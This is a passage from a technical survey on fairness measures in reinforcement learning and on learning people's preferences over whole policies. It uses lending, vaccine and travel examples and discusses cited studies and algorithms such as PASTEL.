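The lender could create the even mixture by tossing a coin once and then always following either X or Y. Each group's expected return is 6. But if X and Y always give the returns in the table, one group gets 10 and the other gets 2 in every run. The lender could instead toss a coin for each applicant. If its decisions don't affect who applies later, the expected returns are the same, and over many applicants both groups end up close to 6 in nearly every run.

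Whether a measure can tell these lenders apart depends on when it takes the average. Let R be the list of group returns in one run and W a welfare function, such as the lowest return:

fairness in expectation = W(average of R over all runs)

fairness in each run = average of W(R) over all runs

When W is the lowest return, the lender that tosses one coin scores 6 for fairness in expectation but 2 for fairness in each run.

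Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue for measuring fairness in each run and then averaging over runs. They use Nash welfare, which for two people is the square root of the product of their returns. In their example, one policy gives returns of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always gives both people slightly less than 0.5. If returns are averaged before Nash welfare is calculated, the random policy scores higher. But its Nash welfare is zero in every run, so averaging Nash welfare over runs favours the other policy. Fan and colleagues prove that even finding a policy arbitrarily close to the best average Nash welfare is computationally intractable, whereas efficient methods exist for maximising the Nash welfare of average returns.

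Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, that only the welfare of expected returns guarantees fair treatment. But their method rewards each step by how much it changes welfare within the current run. These changes add up to the welfare of that run, so the method maximises average welfare over runs rather than the welfare of expected returns. For the lender that tosses one coin, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, average welfare is 4.4 and the welfare of expected returns is 6.

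Each approach handles some cases badly. Fairness in expectation can be satisfied by a coin toss at the start, but applicants from B live through only one run, and the toss doesn't answer their complaint if the lender has favoured A for twenty years. In the earlier case of a single loan, however, the worst-off return is zero in every run, so only fairness in expectation favours the coin toss. A lender that cares about both kinds of fairness can include both in its attribute vector.

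### Fairness that depends on history

If each run should be fair, the right decision can depend on what has already happened. Siddique and colleagues give an example in which the returns so far are 10 for A and 2 for B, and the last action can add 1 to either. With a weight of 0.7 on the lower return and 0.3 on the higher, helping B gives welfare of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.1, and helping A gives 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 11 = 4.7. If A had 2 and B had 10, helping A would be better. A policy whose only input is the current applicant can't make the right choice in both cases.

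The timing of benefits can matter as well as the total. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of sending 80,000 vaccines to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then the same to country B. The other sends each country 10,000 every month. Each country ends up with 40,000 under either plan, but under the first, B gets nothing for two months, when early doses could prevent illness.

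Alamdari and colleagues describe fairness over time with three components: a running record of how well each party is doing, a rule for when to check it, and a function that combines the checks into a score. The rule for when to check gives four versions:

- Long-term fairness checks the record only at the end.
- Periodic fairness checks it at regular intervals, such as every month.
- Anytime fairness checks it after every step.
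- Bounded fairness checks it when some condition holds, such as after each million doses.

The two vaccine plans are equally fair in the long term, but the differences between the countries' totals at each monthly check add up to 20,000 + 40,000 + 20,000 + 0 = 80,000 under the first plan and zero under the second.

A policy that aims for this kind of fairness needs the record as part of its state. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when the record has a finite number of possible values and a finite-state machine can work out the current value by reading the history step by step. As with reward machines, a record of the last decision meets this condition, but an unbounded count doesn't. In practice, a lender that makes 40 decisions never needs to count beyond 40. To compare the groups, it can store only how many more loans one group has received than the other.

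*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving past outcomes less weight over time, so that the record stays bounded however long the run lasts. Suppose the lender multiplies its old tally by 0.9 before adding 1 for each new loan. The tally then never exceeds 10, and a loan made twenty steps ago counts for 0.12. This makes learning easier, but old unfairness gradually stops counting, which people who suffered from it may not accept.

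Alamdari and colleagues also developed FairQCM, a learning algorithm that trains on hypothetical records. After each real decision, it calculates what would have happened if the record had been different, for example if B had been two loans further behind. This requires no new data because the record doesn't affect how applicants behave.

The FairQCM algorithm was tested in two simulations. In one, a shop bakes a doughnut at each of 100 steps and gives it to one of five customers, each of whom is at the counter 80% of the time. In the other, a lender makes 40 decisions about four applicants, two from group A and two from group B. Applicants from group A start with a 50% chance of repaying, and those from group B with a 90% chance. At each step the lender loses points equal to the difference between the groups' total loans, and it must end with a profit margin of at least 10%. FairQCM achieved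 the best fairness scores in both simulations, and all the methods tested in the lending simulation met the profit target.

The other learning algorithms also had memory, so the results show which kind of memory works best, not how much memory helps. The lending score compares numbers of loans rather than approval rates. The two are similar here because the groups are the same size and apply equally often. If group A had twice as many applicants, equal numbers of loans would mean that its approval rate was half the other group's.

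### What fairness costs

In the lending simulation by Wen and colleagues, greatly reducing the approval gap cost the lender very little. They based the applicants on US credit-score data and capped the gap at 0.10.

| Policy | Lender's reward | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Constraint that ignores feedback | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Constraint that allows for feedback | 10.40 | 0.10 |
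| Same chance of approval for everyone | 10.00 | 0 |

With the constraint that allows for feedback, the gap fell by three quarters and the reward by 0.3%. The constraint that ignores feedback missed its target because the lender's decisions changed the applicants. Giving everyone the same chance closed the gap completely but reduced the reward by 4%, which is probably more than necessary because that policy ignores what the lender knows about each applicant. Wen and colleagues chose by hand how much a denial harms an applicant, so the reductions in reward could be quite different for a real lender.

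Learning can take much longer if the algorithm must be fair at every step along the way. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, require that an algorithm never be more likely to choose one action than another unless the first has a higher long-term reward. They prove that the time needed to learn a good policy under this rule can grow exponentially with the number of states.

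Their proof uses a chain of states in which one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The last state may give a higher reward than the others, but the agent can't learn this until it gets there. Until then it has no grounds for favouring either action, so it must choose at random. If the last state is twenty moves away, the chance of reaching it without being sent back is about one in a million. Jabbari and colleagues also study a weaker rule, which only forbids favouring an action that is substantially worse. Under this rule, the learning time grows only polynomially with the number of states, but still grows exponentially as the agent gives more weight to distant rewards.

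Jabbari and colleagues define fairness by the value of each action to the decision-maker, so this result doesn't show that treating groups equally is as demanding. There is always a policy that maximises this value and satisfies their rule. A lender could therefore satisfy the rule and still have a large gap in approval rates between groups. Jabbari and colleagues acknowledge that the rule allows an algorithm to favour group A when A's candidates are better and to choose at random when group B's are better.

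In more recent work, Siddique and colleagues try to make a trained policy fairer by adjusting its action probabilities as it runs, leaving the policy itself unchanged. The adjustments use a separate network that estimates how each action affects Gini welfare. In a simulated conservation task, this gave the scarcer of two species a larger population than either ordinary training or training directly for Gini welfare.

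The results were mixed in a harvesting task where the aim was to spread returns across four crops. The table shows results for policies trained with PPO, a common algorithm.

| Policy | Total return | Lowest return for any crop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 700 | 0.01 |
| Adjusted after training | 804 | 0.03 |
| Trained for Gini welfare | 483 | 52 |

The adjustment raised the total and made the returns slightly less uneven, but the worst-off crop still got almost nothing. With two other training algorithms, even training directly for Gini welfare left the lowest return close to zero. A higher combined score is therefore weak evidence that the worst-off group has benefited.

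*A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* measures long-term fairness by how much each group's qualifications, such as credit scores, are expected to improve. It divides the difference between the groups into a direct effect of the policy, an indirect effect and a spurious effect. This helps show what a lender can change, because the direct effect responds most to training.

### Which measure people prefer

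Many people want a fair division of money between borrowers to reflect both equality and ability to repay. *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2018) reports an experiment on dividing $50,000 between two loan applicants with different repayment rates. In every version, participants rated dividing the money in proportion to the repayment rates as fairer than dividing it equally. When the rates differed by only 5%, they also rated an equal division as fairer than giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate. In another version, they rated giving everything to that applicant as fairer than an equal division.

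Studies disagree about which formal definition of fairness people prefer. *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019) asked people to choose between definitions for predicting crime and skin cancer, and they most often chose equal rates across groups. *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (2024) cites a survey of 502 online workers, who leaned towards equal opportunity.

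The largest of these surveys suggests that preferences vary by country. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,000 people in each of four countries to choose a fairness measure for hiring, a student art prize and an employee award. The most popular choice was equalised odds in China, equal numbers from each group in France, and equal opportunity in Japan and the United States. Only 30% to 40% of people in each country chose the same measure in all three scenarios, but random choices among four measures would produce just 6%, so the answers are not just noise.

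But many participants didn't understand the measures. Sasaki and colleagues analysed only those who answered at least four of eight comprehension questions correctly, which left 1,533 of the 4,000 people, only 241 of them in France. They suggest that equal numbers may have been popular in France partly because that measure is the easiest to understand.

Other surveys measure how much people would give up for fairness. In a hiring survey reported in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026), participants preferred selecting the most qualified candidates over treating groups similarly or treating similar individuals similarly. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues surveyed 777 people in the United States about automated decisions. The table shows how many chose fairness over each alternative in two of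 the four scenarios.

| Fairness against | Mortgages | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | 32% |
| Privacy of the people in the training data | 40% | 76% |
| Protection from manipulation | 33% | 51% |

The privacy row refers to the risk that an employee could find out whether a particular person's data was used. The results suggest that the weight people give to fairness depends on both the setting and the alternative.

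The accuracy result is less clear than it looks, because the option with no bias also gave "highly incorrect" results, a very large loss to accept for fairness. In the simulation by Wen and colleagues, removing most of the approval gap reduced the lender's reward by 0.3%. The survey doesn't show how many people would reject fairness if the loss were that small. Bosri and colleagues also found that participants often regarded unfair results as inaccurate, so some may not have accepted that they were choosing between fairness and accuracy.

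Researchers can also infer a welfare function from people's choices between outcomes instead of asking them about definitions of fairness. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, prove that this is possible with a manageable number of comparisons, even if some judgements are wrong. They study power means, a family of functions that ranges from the average return to the lowest return.

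Gini weights, for example, can be inferred from a regulator's preferences. Suppose the regulator prefers returns of 4 and 4 to returns of 10 and 2. If w₁ is the weight on the lower return, then 4 must be greater than 2w₁ + 10(1 − w₁), so w₁ is above 0.75. If the regulator also prefers 10 and 2 to 3 and 3, then w₁ is below 0.875. These two answers place w₁ between 0.75 and 0.875, and the regulator can give them without knowing what a Gini function is.

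### A moral choice inside a number

A common objection to fairness scores is that a single number hides a contested moral choice. A Gini welfare of 5.6, for example, depends on weights that reflect how much the people who chose them care about the worse-off group. Alamdari and colleagues describe the definition of fairness as a design choice "with normative and political implications".

Supporters can reply that every loan policy makes such a choice, and that explicit weights let other people see it. If w₁ is 0.75, a gain for the worse-off group counts three times as much as an equal gain for the better-off group, and returns of 10 and 2 are as good as 4 and 4. A regulator who finds this unacceptable can ask for a different weight. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) makes this easier by training one network to produce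 policies for many different weights, so that users can choose among them after training. In three simulated tasks, its methods achieved higher Gini welfare than standard multi-objective methods.

The reply is convincing about the weights, but someone must also decide which groups to compare, what counts as a benefit, how long to keep the record, and whether to judge fairness in expectation or in each run. Impartiality is itself a moral position. Policies X and Y tie under any Gini weights, so a regulator who thinks past discrimination gives B a stronger claim can't use the weights to express that view.

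Combining several people's weights can also hide their disagreement. If half the public would set w₁ at 0.55 and the other half at 0.95, the average is 0.75, which nobody would choose. A lender that uses a combined score should therefore publish its approval gap and each group's return with the score, and say whose weights it used.

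## Asking people to compare two policies

The regulator whose two answers narrowed down a Gini weight was comparing short lists of returns. To learn preferences over policies, researchers need people to compare policies, which are much harder to present than lists of returns.

Methods for learning preferences over whole policies usually ask people to compare policies rather than score them. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making (2018)* gives the standard reasons: people find it unnatural to express how much they like something as a number, and the number may change with their mood, whereas their comparisons are more consistent over time.

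### What to show a person

| What the person sees | What they can judge from it | What they can't judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| A single step | One decision | What led to it or followed from it |
| A trajectory | How one run went | How often such runs happen |
| A weighted set of trajectories | Average results | How the policy is written |
| A list of attribute values | Anything on the list | Anything else |
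| The written policy | Its rules and its length | Its results |

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, reject asking people to compare individual actions. In navigation, for example, comparing two turns is pointless because a turn means little except as part of a route. They also doubt that people can judge a policy from a full table of states and actions, since nobody could tell from such a table how safe a car is.

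Milani and colleagues ask people to compare decision trees, which are shorter than tables. But it is hard to predict a policy's results from its tree. A regulator who reads "Approve anyone with a credit score above 600" cannot tell what the approval rate in group B will be without knowing how many people in B have such scores. Watching the policy run, however many times, does not show how many leaves the tree has. A regulator who cares about both the results and the size of the tree needs to see the runs and the tree, or a summary that covers both.

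The shortest summary of a policy is its attribute vector. It is quick to read, but readers can't see anything it leaves out, such as the postcode test in the earlier example.

### Why single runs mislead

Most methods show people single trajectories or clips. Shao and colleagues point out that this causes problems when one policy produces good or bad runs at random and another always produces mediocre ones.

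Suppose the first policy has a return of 10 in 40% of runs and 0 in the rest, and the second always has a return of 3. The first has the higher average return, 4 compared with 3. But someone who sees one run from each will prefer the second policy's run 60% of the time. These preferences would be the same if the first policy's good runs returned 100 or 3.1, although its average return would then be 40 or 1.24.

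*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result. In its example, an agent can play safe for a reward of 0, or take a gamble that is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, someone who always picks the run with the higher reward will rank winning above playing safe, and playing safe above losing. So even infinitely many such answers aren't enough to determine whether the agent should gamble.

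Human error makes the problem less severe, because under the Bradley–Terry model people make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. If ten units of reward are worth one unit of utility, people prefer the winning run to the safe one 75% of the time when the prize is 11, and 71% of the time when it is 9. With enough answers, a learner can detect this gap. But it then infers the size of the prize from how often people make mistakes, and people also make mistakes because they are tired or not paying attention.

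Comparing the policies directly avoids the problem. A person who knows that the gamble wins 11 half the time and loses 10 half the time can say whether to take it.

### Finding hidden weights with few questions

Shao and colleagues designed an algorithm that learns a user's priorities from such comparisons. It needs a full description of the environment, including the probability of every transition, and assumes that every run has the same number of steps, H. Each step earns k rewards, one for each objective, such as speed or scenery. A policy π has k expected returns, V₁(π) to Vₖ(π), which form its value vector. The user has hidden, non-negative weights, w₁ to wₖ, and values the policy at the weighted sum of these returns.

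When two policies differ in value by more than a small amount ε, the user prefers the better one. Otherwise the user can't tell them apart. The algorithm is not given ε.

A comparison shows which policy is better but not by how much. To measure the difference, Shao and colleagues use a policy that does nothing and earns zero on every objective, such as staying at home instead of travelling. Following π with probability 0.7 and otherwise doing nothing is worth exactly 0.7 times as much as π. If the user can't choose between this mixture and another policy, that policy must be worth about 0.7 times as much as π. Shao and colleagues suggest that a coffee seller could learn a customer's taste in the same way, by diluting the coffee with water.

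The algorithm has four steps:

1. For each objective, compute the policy that maximises it. Ask the user to compare these policies, and keep the winner as a benchmark.
2. Find more policies whose value vectors aren't combinations of those already chosen, until there are no more to find. This needs no questions. Together with the benchmark, these are the basis policies, and there are at most k of them.
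3. For each of the other basis policies, use binary search to find a mixture of the benchmark and doing nothing that the user can't tell from it. If the policy is worth more than the benchmark, dilute the policy instead.
4. Each search gives one equation for the weights. Solve the equations, then compute the best policy for those weights.

The second step looks for policies that differ strongly from those already chosen, because otherwise small errors in the answers would become large errors in the weights. It doesn't just reuse the policies from the first step, because their value vectors may be combinations of one another.

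Suppose a regulator's hidden weights are 1 for the lender's profit and 2 for the benefit to group B, and that ε is 0.3. Policy P is the most profitable, with a value vector of (10, 2), and policy F is the best for group B, with (4, 8). They are worth 14 and 20 to the regulator, so F wins the first comparison and becomes the benchmark. The regulator then compares P with mixtures of F and making no loans:

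| Probability of following F | Value of the mixture | Regulator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | P is better |
| 0.75 | 15 | The mixture is better |
| 0.625 | 12.5 | P is better |
| 0.6875 | 13.75 | Can't tell |

So P is worth about 0.6875 times as much as F:

10w₁ + 2w₂ = 0.6875 × (4w₁ + 8w₂)

After five questions to the regulator, this gives w₂ = 2.07w₁, which is close to the true ratio of 2. Only the ratio matters, because doubling both weights doesn't change which policy is best.

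The number of questions grows in proportion to k log(k/ε). With four objectives, for example, the first step takes three comparisons. The algorithm then searches for three ratios, each between 0 and 8. Narrowing each ratio to within about 0.01 takes about ten questions, so the total is about 33.

The guarantee on the final policy is weaker. The policy can fall short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to the cube root of ε, so the user would have to be eight times as discerning to halve this limit. Asking more questions doesn't lower the limit, because ε is a property of the user. The limit also grows exponentially with the number of basis policies. With three objectives and three basis policies, ε^(1/3) is multiplied by about 2,200, ignoring an unspecified constant in the theorem. A variant that ignores directions in which policies hardly differ reduces this factor to about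 11. It needs an estimate of ε, which it can get by asking the user to compare the benchmark with slightly diluted versions of itself. Shao and colleagues don't know whether the cube root is the best possible.

The method suits expected returns better than other attributes, such as fairness or the size of a decision tree, where a 70% chance of following a policy isn't worth 70% as much as the policy. A lender that makes no loans has no approval gap, so it gets the best possible fairness score rather than zero. Mixing a large decision tree with the rule "deny everyone" doesn't make the tree any shorter.

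### Showing a policy as a few runs

The example assumed that the regulator knew what each policy would do. Shao and colleagues propose showing each policy as a small set of trajectories with weights that add to 1. The policy must be able to produce every trajectory in the set, and the weighted average of their returns must equal the policy's value vector. Their travel example compares two ways to get to the airport. Driving takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten but three hours if there is an accident, while the subway always takes one hour.

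At most k + 1 trajectories are enough because, by Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in k dimensions is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of those points. Applying the theorem directly would require a list of every possible trajectory, and with 100 states and 20 steps there could be 10⁴⁰ of them. Shao and colleagues instead build the set one step at a time. They keep at most k + 1 partial trajectories, extend each by every possible next state, reduce the set to at most k + 1 again, and repeat until the trajectories are complete.

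A random sample of runs would be simpler, and its averages would usually be close to the true ones. But if a car crashes once in 10,000 trips, a sample of a few hundred will probably contain no crashes, so a user who cares only about safety will see no difference between that car and a safe one.

The weights in these sets preserve averages, not the chance of each run. Consider the even policy from earlier sections, which approves five in six applicants from each group, and suppose each run has one applicant from A and one from B. If the objectives are loans to A and loans to B, at least two different sets represent the policy exactly:

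| Run | True chance | Weight in one set | Weight in another set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approved | 69% | 83% | 67% |
| Only A approved | 14% | – | 17% |
| Only B approved | 14% | – | 17% |
| Both denied | 3% | 17% | – |

Both sets give the right approval rates. But a regulator who sees the first will think the lender always treats the two applicants alike, and one who sees the second will think it treats them differently a third of the time, when it actually does so 28% of the time. These errors don't matter to a user who cares only about the two objectives. If a regulator also cares about equal treatment within each run, the designer would have to add it as a third objective. The set could then contain all four runs, and their weights would have to equal their true probabilities.

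Shao and colleagues suggest that people could compare such sets in practice, but they support the method with proofs rather than a user study.

### A question about policies, an answer about steps

Although the user compares whole policies, the algorithm learns a step-wise reward. Each Vᵢ(π) is an expected sum of rewards, so the user's value for a policy is its expected return under one combined reward, the weighted sum of the k rewards at each step. Any standard algorithm can then find the best policy, but the method can't learn preferences that step-wise rewards can't express.

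In the airport example, the drive takes 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 180 = 54 minutes on average, and the subway takes 60. If travel time is the only objective, a user in this model must prefer to drive. But someone with a flight to catch may sensibly prefer the subway, to avoid a one in ten chance of arriving two hours late. The algorithm would never detect this preference, because with only one objective there are no weights to compare, so it asks no questions and recommends driving.

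The designer can fix this case by adding "arrives within 90 minutes" as a second objective, as long as the state records how much time has passed. The drive meets this objective on 90% of runs, and the subway meets it on every run. If arriving on time is worth w minutes, the subway is better when w − 60 > 0.9w − 54, or w > 60. This works because each run is either on time or late, so it wouldn't work for an approval gap.

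The designer also has to think of the second objective before asking any questions. A user comparing whole policies can express a preference for caution, but the model can't represent that preference unless someone anticipated it.

### How people judge behaviour

Several experiments on what people respond to when they judge an agent show that the usual model of human answers is wrong in some respects, but not that people's underlying goals are impossible to express step by step.

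MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. Participants gave feedback after every step, from −50 (severe punishment) to +50 (generous praise). Each participant trained the dog for three rounds. In the first two, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third, every dog took the same acceptable but indirect route. The table shows the feedback on the first step of that round.

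| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a bad dog praised the same step that the others criticized. The difference between the last two groups wasn't statistically significant, so the main finding is that people reward improvement.

A learner that treats this feedback as a reward will therefore make mistakes. But all the participants had the same goal, which a step-wise reward can express. MacGlashan and colleagues model the feedback as an advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the current policy would do on average, and which can be calculated from an ordinary step-wise reward. The experiment is strong evidence that people consider the policy when they judge a step, but only weak evidence that they want a property of the whole policy.

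*Policy Shaping with Human Teachers* reports an experiment in which 26 people trained an agent to play a game like Pac-Man. The usefulness of their feedback depended on their instructions and on whether the algorithm treated silence as approval or disapproval. Overall, their feedback produced a better player than feedback from a program given one winning strategy, perhaps because the people didn't discourage other ways to win.

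Knox and colleagues studied comparisons between clips. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. They propose that people instead prefer the clip with less regret:

regret = sum over steps of (value of the best action − value of the action taken)

Here the value of an action is the expected return from taking it and then acting optimally. In one example, a clip ends as a car speeds towards a wall, while in another clip a car scrapes a wall as it escapes from a crash. The first clip has the higher total reward because the car hasn't hit the wall yet, but the second has less regret, and most people would probably prefer it.

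The two models also differ in how they account for luck. In the lender example, an approval earns 0.3 on average but loses 0.6 if the borrower defaults. Suppose one clip shows an approval followed by a default, and another shows a denial, which earns 0. The denial has the higher total reward. But if decisions don't affect later applicants, the approval has no regret, because it had the higher expected reward, and the denial has a regret of 0.3.

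To test the models, Knox and colleagues taught people to drive a delivery van around a grid, with every reward expressed in dollars. They then asked each person to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people. They scored each model on a standard measure of prediction error, where lower is better. Guessing scored 0.69, total reward 0.62 and regret 0.57. Regret was the better model, but people's answers were still hard to predict.

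The choice of model also affected the policies the van learned. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the other model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to one, though the policies from the regret model were usually slightly better.

This experiment can't show how people judge luck, because the van's movements involved no chance. It also can't reveal preferences that step-wise rewards don't capture, because Knox and colleagues had told participants which reward to maximise. Regret offers a way to learn from single runs in the earlier gamble. If the prize is 11, someone who judges by regret will prefer a run in which the gamble lost to one that played safe. But they must already know the odds, which the run doesn't show.

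A later paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), explains why assuming that people judge by total reward often works even when they judge by regret. In that case, the algorithm learns how much worse each action is than the best one. An agent that treats this quantity as a reward still has the right optimal policies if the estimates are exact. If they contain errors and the agent can return to an earlier state, it may learn to go in circles to collect a reward that doesn't exist.

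### Asking about named attributes

A comparison shows the learner which option is better but not why. In *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022) let users give a reason instead. A user watches a robot walk and asks for softer movement or smaller steps, and the robot tries again.

To teach the system what the words mean, its designers first rank clips by each attribute, for example from the softest movement to the least soft. A neural network learns from these rankings to score new clips, and a second network learns a reward for behaviour that matches any given list of scores. The user then guides a binary search. If the user asks for softer steps, the system discards the lower half of the remaining range for softness and tries the middle of the upper half.

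Guan and colleagues tested this approach against learning from ordinary comparisons. In each of four simulated tasks, they chose 20 target behaviours and counted how many answers it took to reach each one, up to a limit of 500. They averaged these counts over successful attempts only.

| Task | Success with attributes | Average answers | Success with comparisons | Average answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
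| Walking robot | 100% | 3.75 | 100% | 84.6 |
| Changing lanes | 95% | 3.95 | 100% | 162.3 |
| Robot arm | 100% | 2.8 | 60% | 159.5 |
| Moving snake | 85% | 4.17 | 5% | – |

The saving is large, but designers must prepare about 200 labelled clips for each task. Each user saves about 81 answers on the walking task, so if a label takes as much effort as an answer, the labels reduce total effort from the third user onward, or from the second for changing lanes. The experiments also used simulated users, who always knew what they wanted and never confused softness with speed. When Guan and colleagues required a much closer match to the target, success on the walking task fell to 70% with attributes and 35% with comparisons.

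The attributes describe single clips, and the system turns them into a reward for each state, so it can't handle an approval gap as it stands. A lender could still borrow the idea and let a regulator ask for a fairer policy or a smaller tree. But knowing whether the user wants more or less helps with step size and softness because their ideal values are somewhere in the middle, whereas a regulator will nearly always want more fairness and fewer leaves. The lender needs to learn how much fairness the regulator would give up for a smaller tree, or the reverse, and for that the regulator has to compare policies that differ in both.

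### What recent theory assumes

Recent theoretical work has shown how to learn from less feedback and from less reliable answers. Most of it still assumes that a hidden reward for each step explains what people prefer.

| Work | What the person compares | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Two policies, or two weighted sets of runs | Weighted sum of expected returns |
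| Cherukuri and Lala | Two policies or two runs | Weighted sum of returns, with random errors |
| Pavlovic and colleagues | One run from each of two policies | Total hidden reward, with random errors |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | One run from each of two policies | Total hidden reward as the person understands it, with random errors |

In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, Cherukuri and Lala (2025) study how many comparisons it takes to recover a person's weights when the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. The number grows with 1/ε², where ε is now the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. In Shao and colleagues' algorithm, one more question halves the remaining range for a ratio. Much of that speed comes from assuming the user never makes a mistake when two policies are clearly different.

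In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) present an algorithm that runs two policies once each from the same starting state. A person then says only which run was better, so they judge one run from each policy rather than the policies as a whole. For a broad class of environments with smooth rewards and transitions, they prove that the algorithm's average performance approaches that of the best policy as the number of comparisons grows.

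Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, use two numbers to model the competence of the person comparing runs. One measures how consistently the person chooses the run that seems better to them, and the other measures how well they know the true reward. The learner starts with existing comparisons. It then repeatedly samples two plausible estimates of the reward and the environment and runs the best policy for each, and a person says which run was better. The learner performs better when it is given the competence of the person who made the existing comparisons. The paper's general definition allows a run's score to depend on the run as a whole, but the version that Agnihotri and colleagues analyse adds up a score for each step.

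Under all these models, an answer that doesn't fit a step-wise reward can only be a mistake. Suppose a regulator considers four lenders:

| Lender | Approval rate in A | Approval rate in B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 70% | 70% |
| Favours A | 100% | 50% |
| Favours B | 50% | 100% |
| Denies everyone | 0% | 0% |

The regulator prefers the equal lender to each of the others. If a and b are the weights on the two approval rates, the first two preferences require:

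0.7a + 0.7b > a + 0.5b

0.7a + 0.7b > 0.5a + b

Adding these gives 1.4(a + b) > 1.5(a + b), so a + b must be negative. But preferring the equal lender to the one that denies everyone requires 0.7(a + b) > 0, so no weights fit all three answers.

Comparisons of whole policies can therefore reveal that the model is wrong, which comparisons of single runs may not do. But this only works if the learner asks more questions than it needs to calculate the weights. The algorithm of Shao and colleagues stops once it has enough equations to solve for the weights, so it could return two weights for this regulator without detecting the error. A few extra comparisons, chosen to test the weights, would guard against this.

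## An algorithm that learns attribute preferences while it builds policies

PASTEL (Preference Aligned Selection of Trees via Evolutionary Learning), an algorithm by Milani and colleagues, alternates between collecting preferences and building policies. A person compares two decision trees and chooses the better one. PASTEL uses the answers to learn weights for attributes such as performance and size, and it builds new trees to suit those weights before the next comparison. The algorithm of Shao and colleagues instead collects all its answers before it computes the policy it recommends, and it can learn preferences only about expected returns.

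### Why the algorithm breeds its trees

Standard training improves a neural network through many tiny changes to its numbers. A decision tree doesn't allow such small steps, because a test is either in the tree or not. One way around this is to treat each test as an action with its own reward. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) tried this in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* on very simple tasks whose best trees they knew, and reinforcement learning consistently failed to find those trees. They explain that a tree must take the same action in every state that reaches a given leaf, so an agent that builds a tree has to act only on the answers to its tests, and learning is much harder when the agent can't see the full state.

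VIPER avoids this problem by copying a neural policy, but the tree that copies it best doesn't always earn the most reward. Evolutionary search needs only a score for each complete tree. It keeps a population of trees, favours those with high scores, and recombines and alters them to make new ones. The score can depend on anything, including the number of leaves, so the method suits attributes of whole policies.

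Evolving decision trees is a fairly old idea. *Lossless fitness inheritance in genetic algorithms for decision trees* describes GATree, a program that evolved trees to classify data and scored them on accuracy and size, balanced by a fixed parameter. In reinforcement learning, Costa (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Evolutionary Decision Trees*, started from trees that imitate a neural policy, then pruned and evolved them. One resulting seven-node tree solves the task of driving a car out of a valley and is about half the size of the smallest earlier solution. Costa's method produces a varied set of trees for the user to choose from at the end, whereas PASTEL collects the user's preferences during the search.

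### The steps of PASTEL

1. Train a neural policy. Run VIPER several times with different limits on depth, and keep every tree it produces along the way.
2. Compute each tree's attribute vector.
3. Remove every tree that isn't on the Pareto frontier.
4. From the remaining trees, choose the pair whose comparison should teach the most.
5. Ask the person which of the two is better.
6. Use the answer to update several estimates of the person's weights. The experiments used three, which began as different guesses.
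7. For each estimate, run an evolutionary search that starts from the initial trees and looks for trees with high utility under that estimate.
8. Pool the results and return to step 3. After the last question, each estimate votes for the tree it scores highest, and a random draw breaks ties.

PASTEL keeps several estimates because a single one could converge early on a wrong result. While the estimates differ, their searches explore different kinds of tree. They all learn from the same answers, so they should gradually favour similar trees.

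### What one answer changes

The update follows from the Bradley–Terry model. Let f be the attribute vector of a tree, w an estimate of the weights, and p the probability that this estimate gave to the person's choice. With learning rate α, the new estimate is:

new w = w + α(1 − p)(f of chosen tree − f of rejected tree)

Suppose the attributes are performance and size, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the current weights are (0.5, −0.5). Tree P has the vector (0.9, 0.8) and tree Q has (0.8, 0.2), so Q performs slightly worse but is much smaller. Their utilities are:

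u(P) = 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.05

u(Q) = 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30

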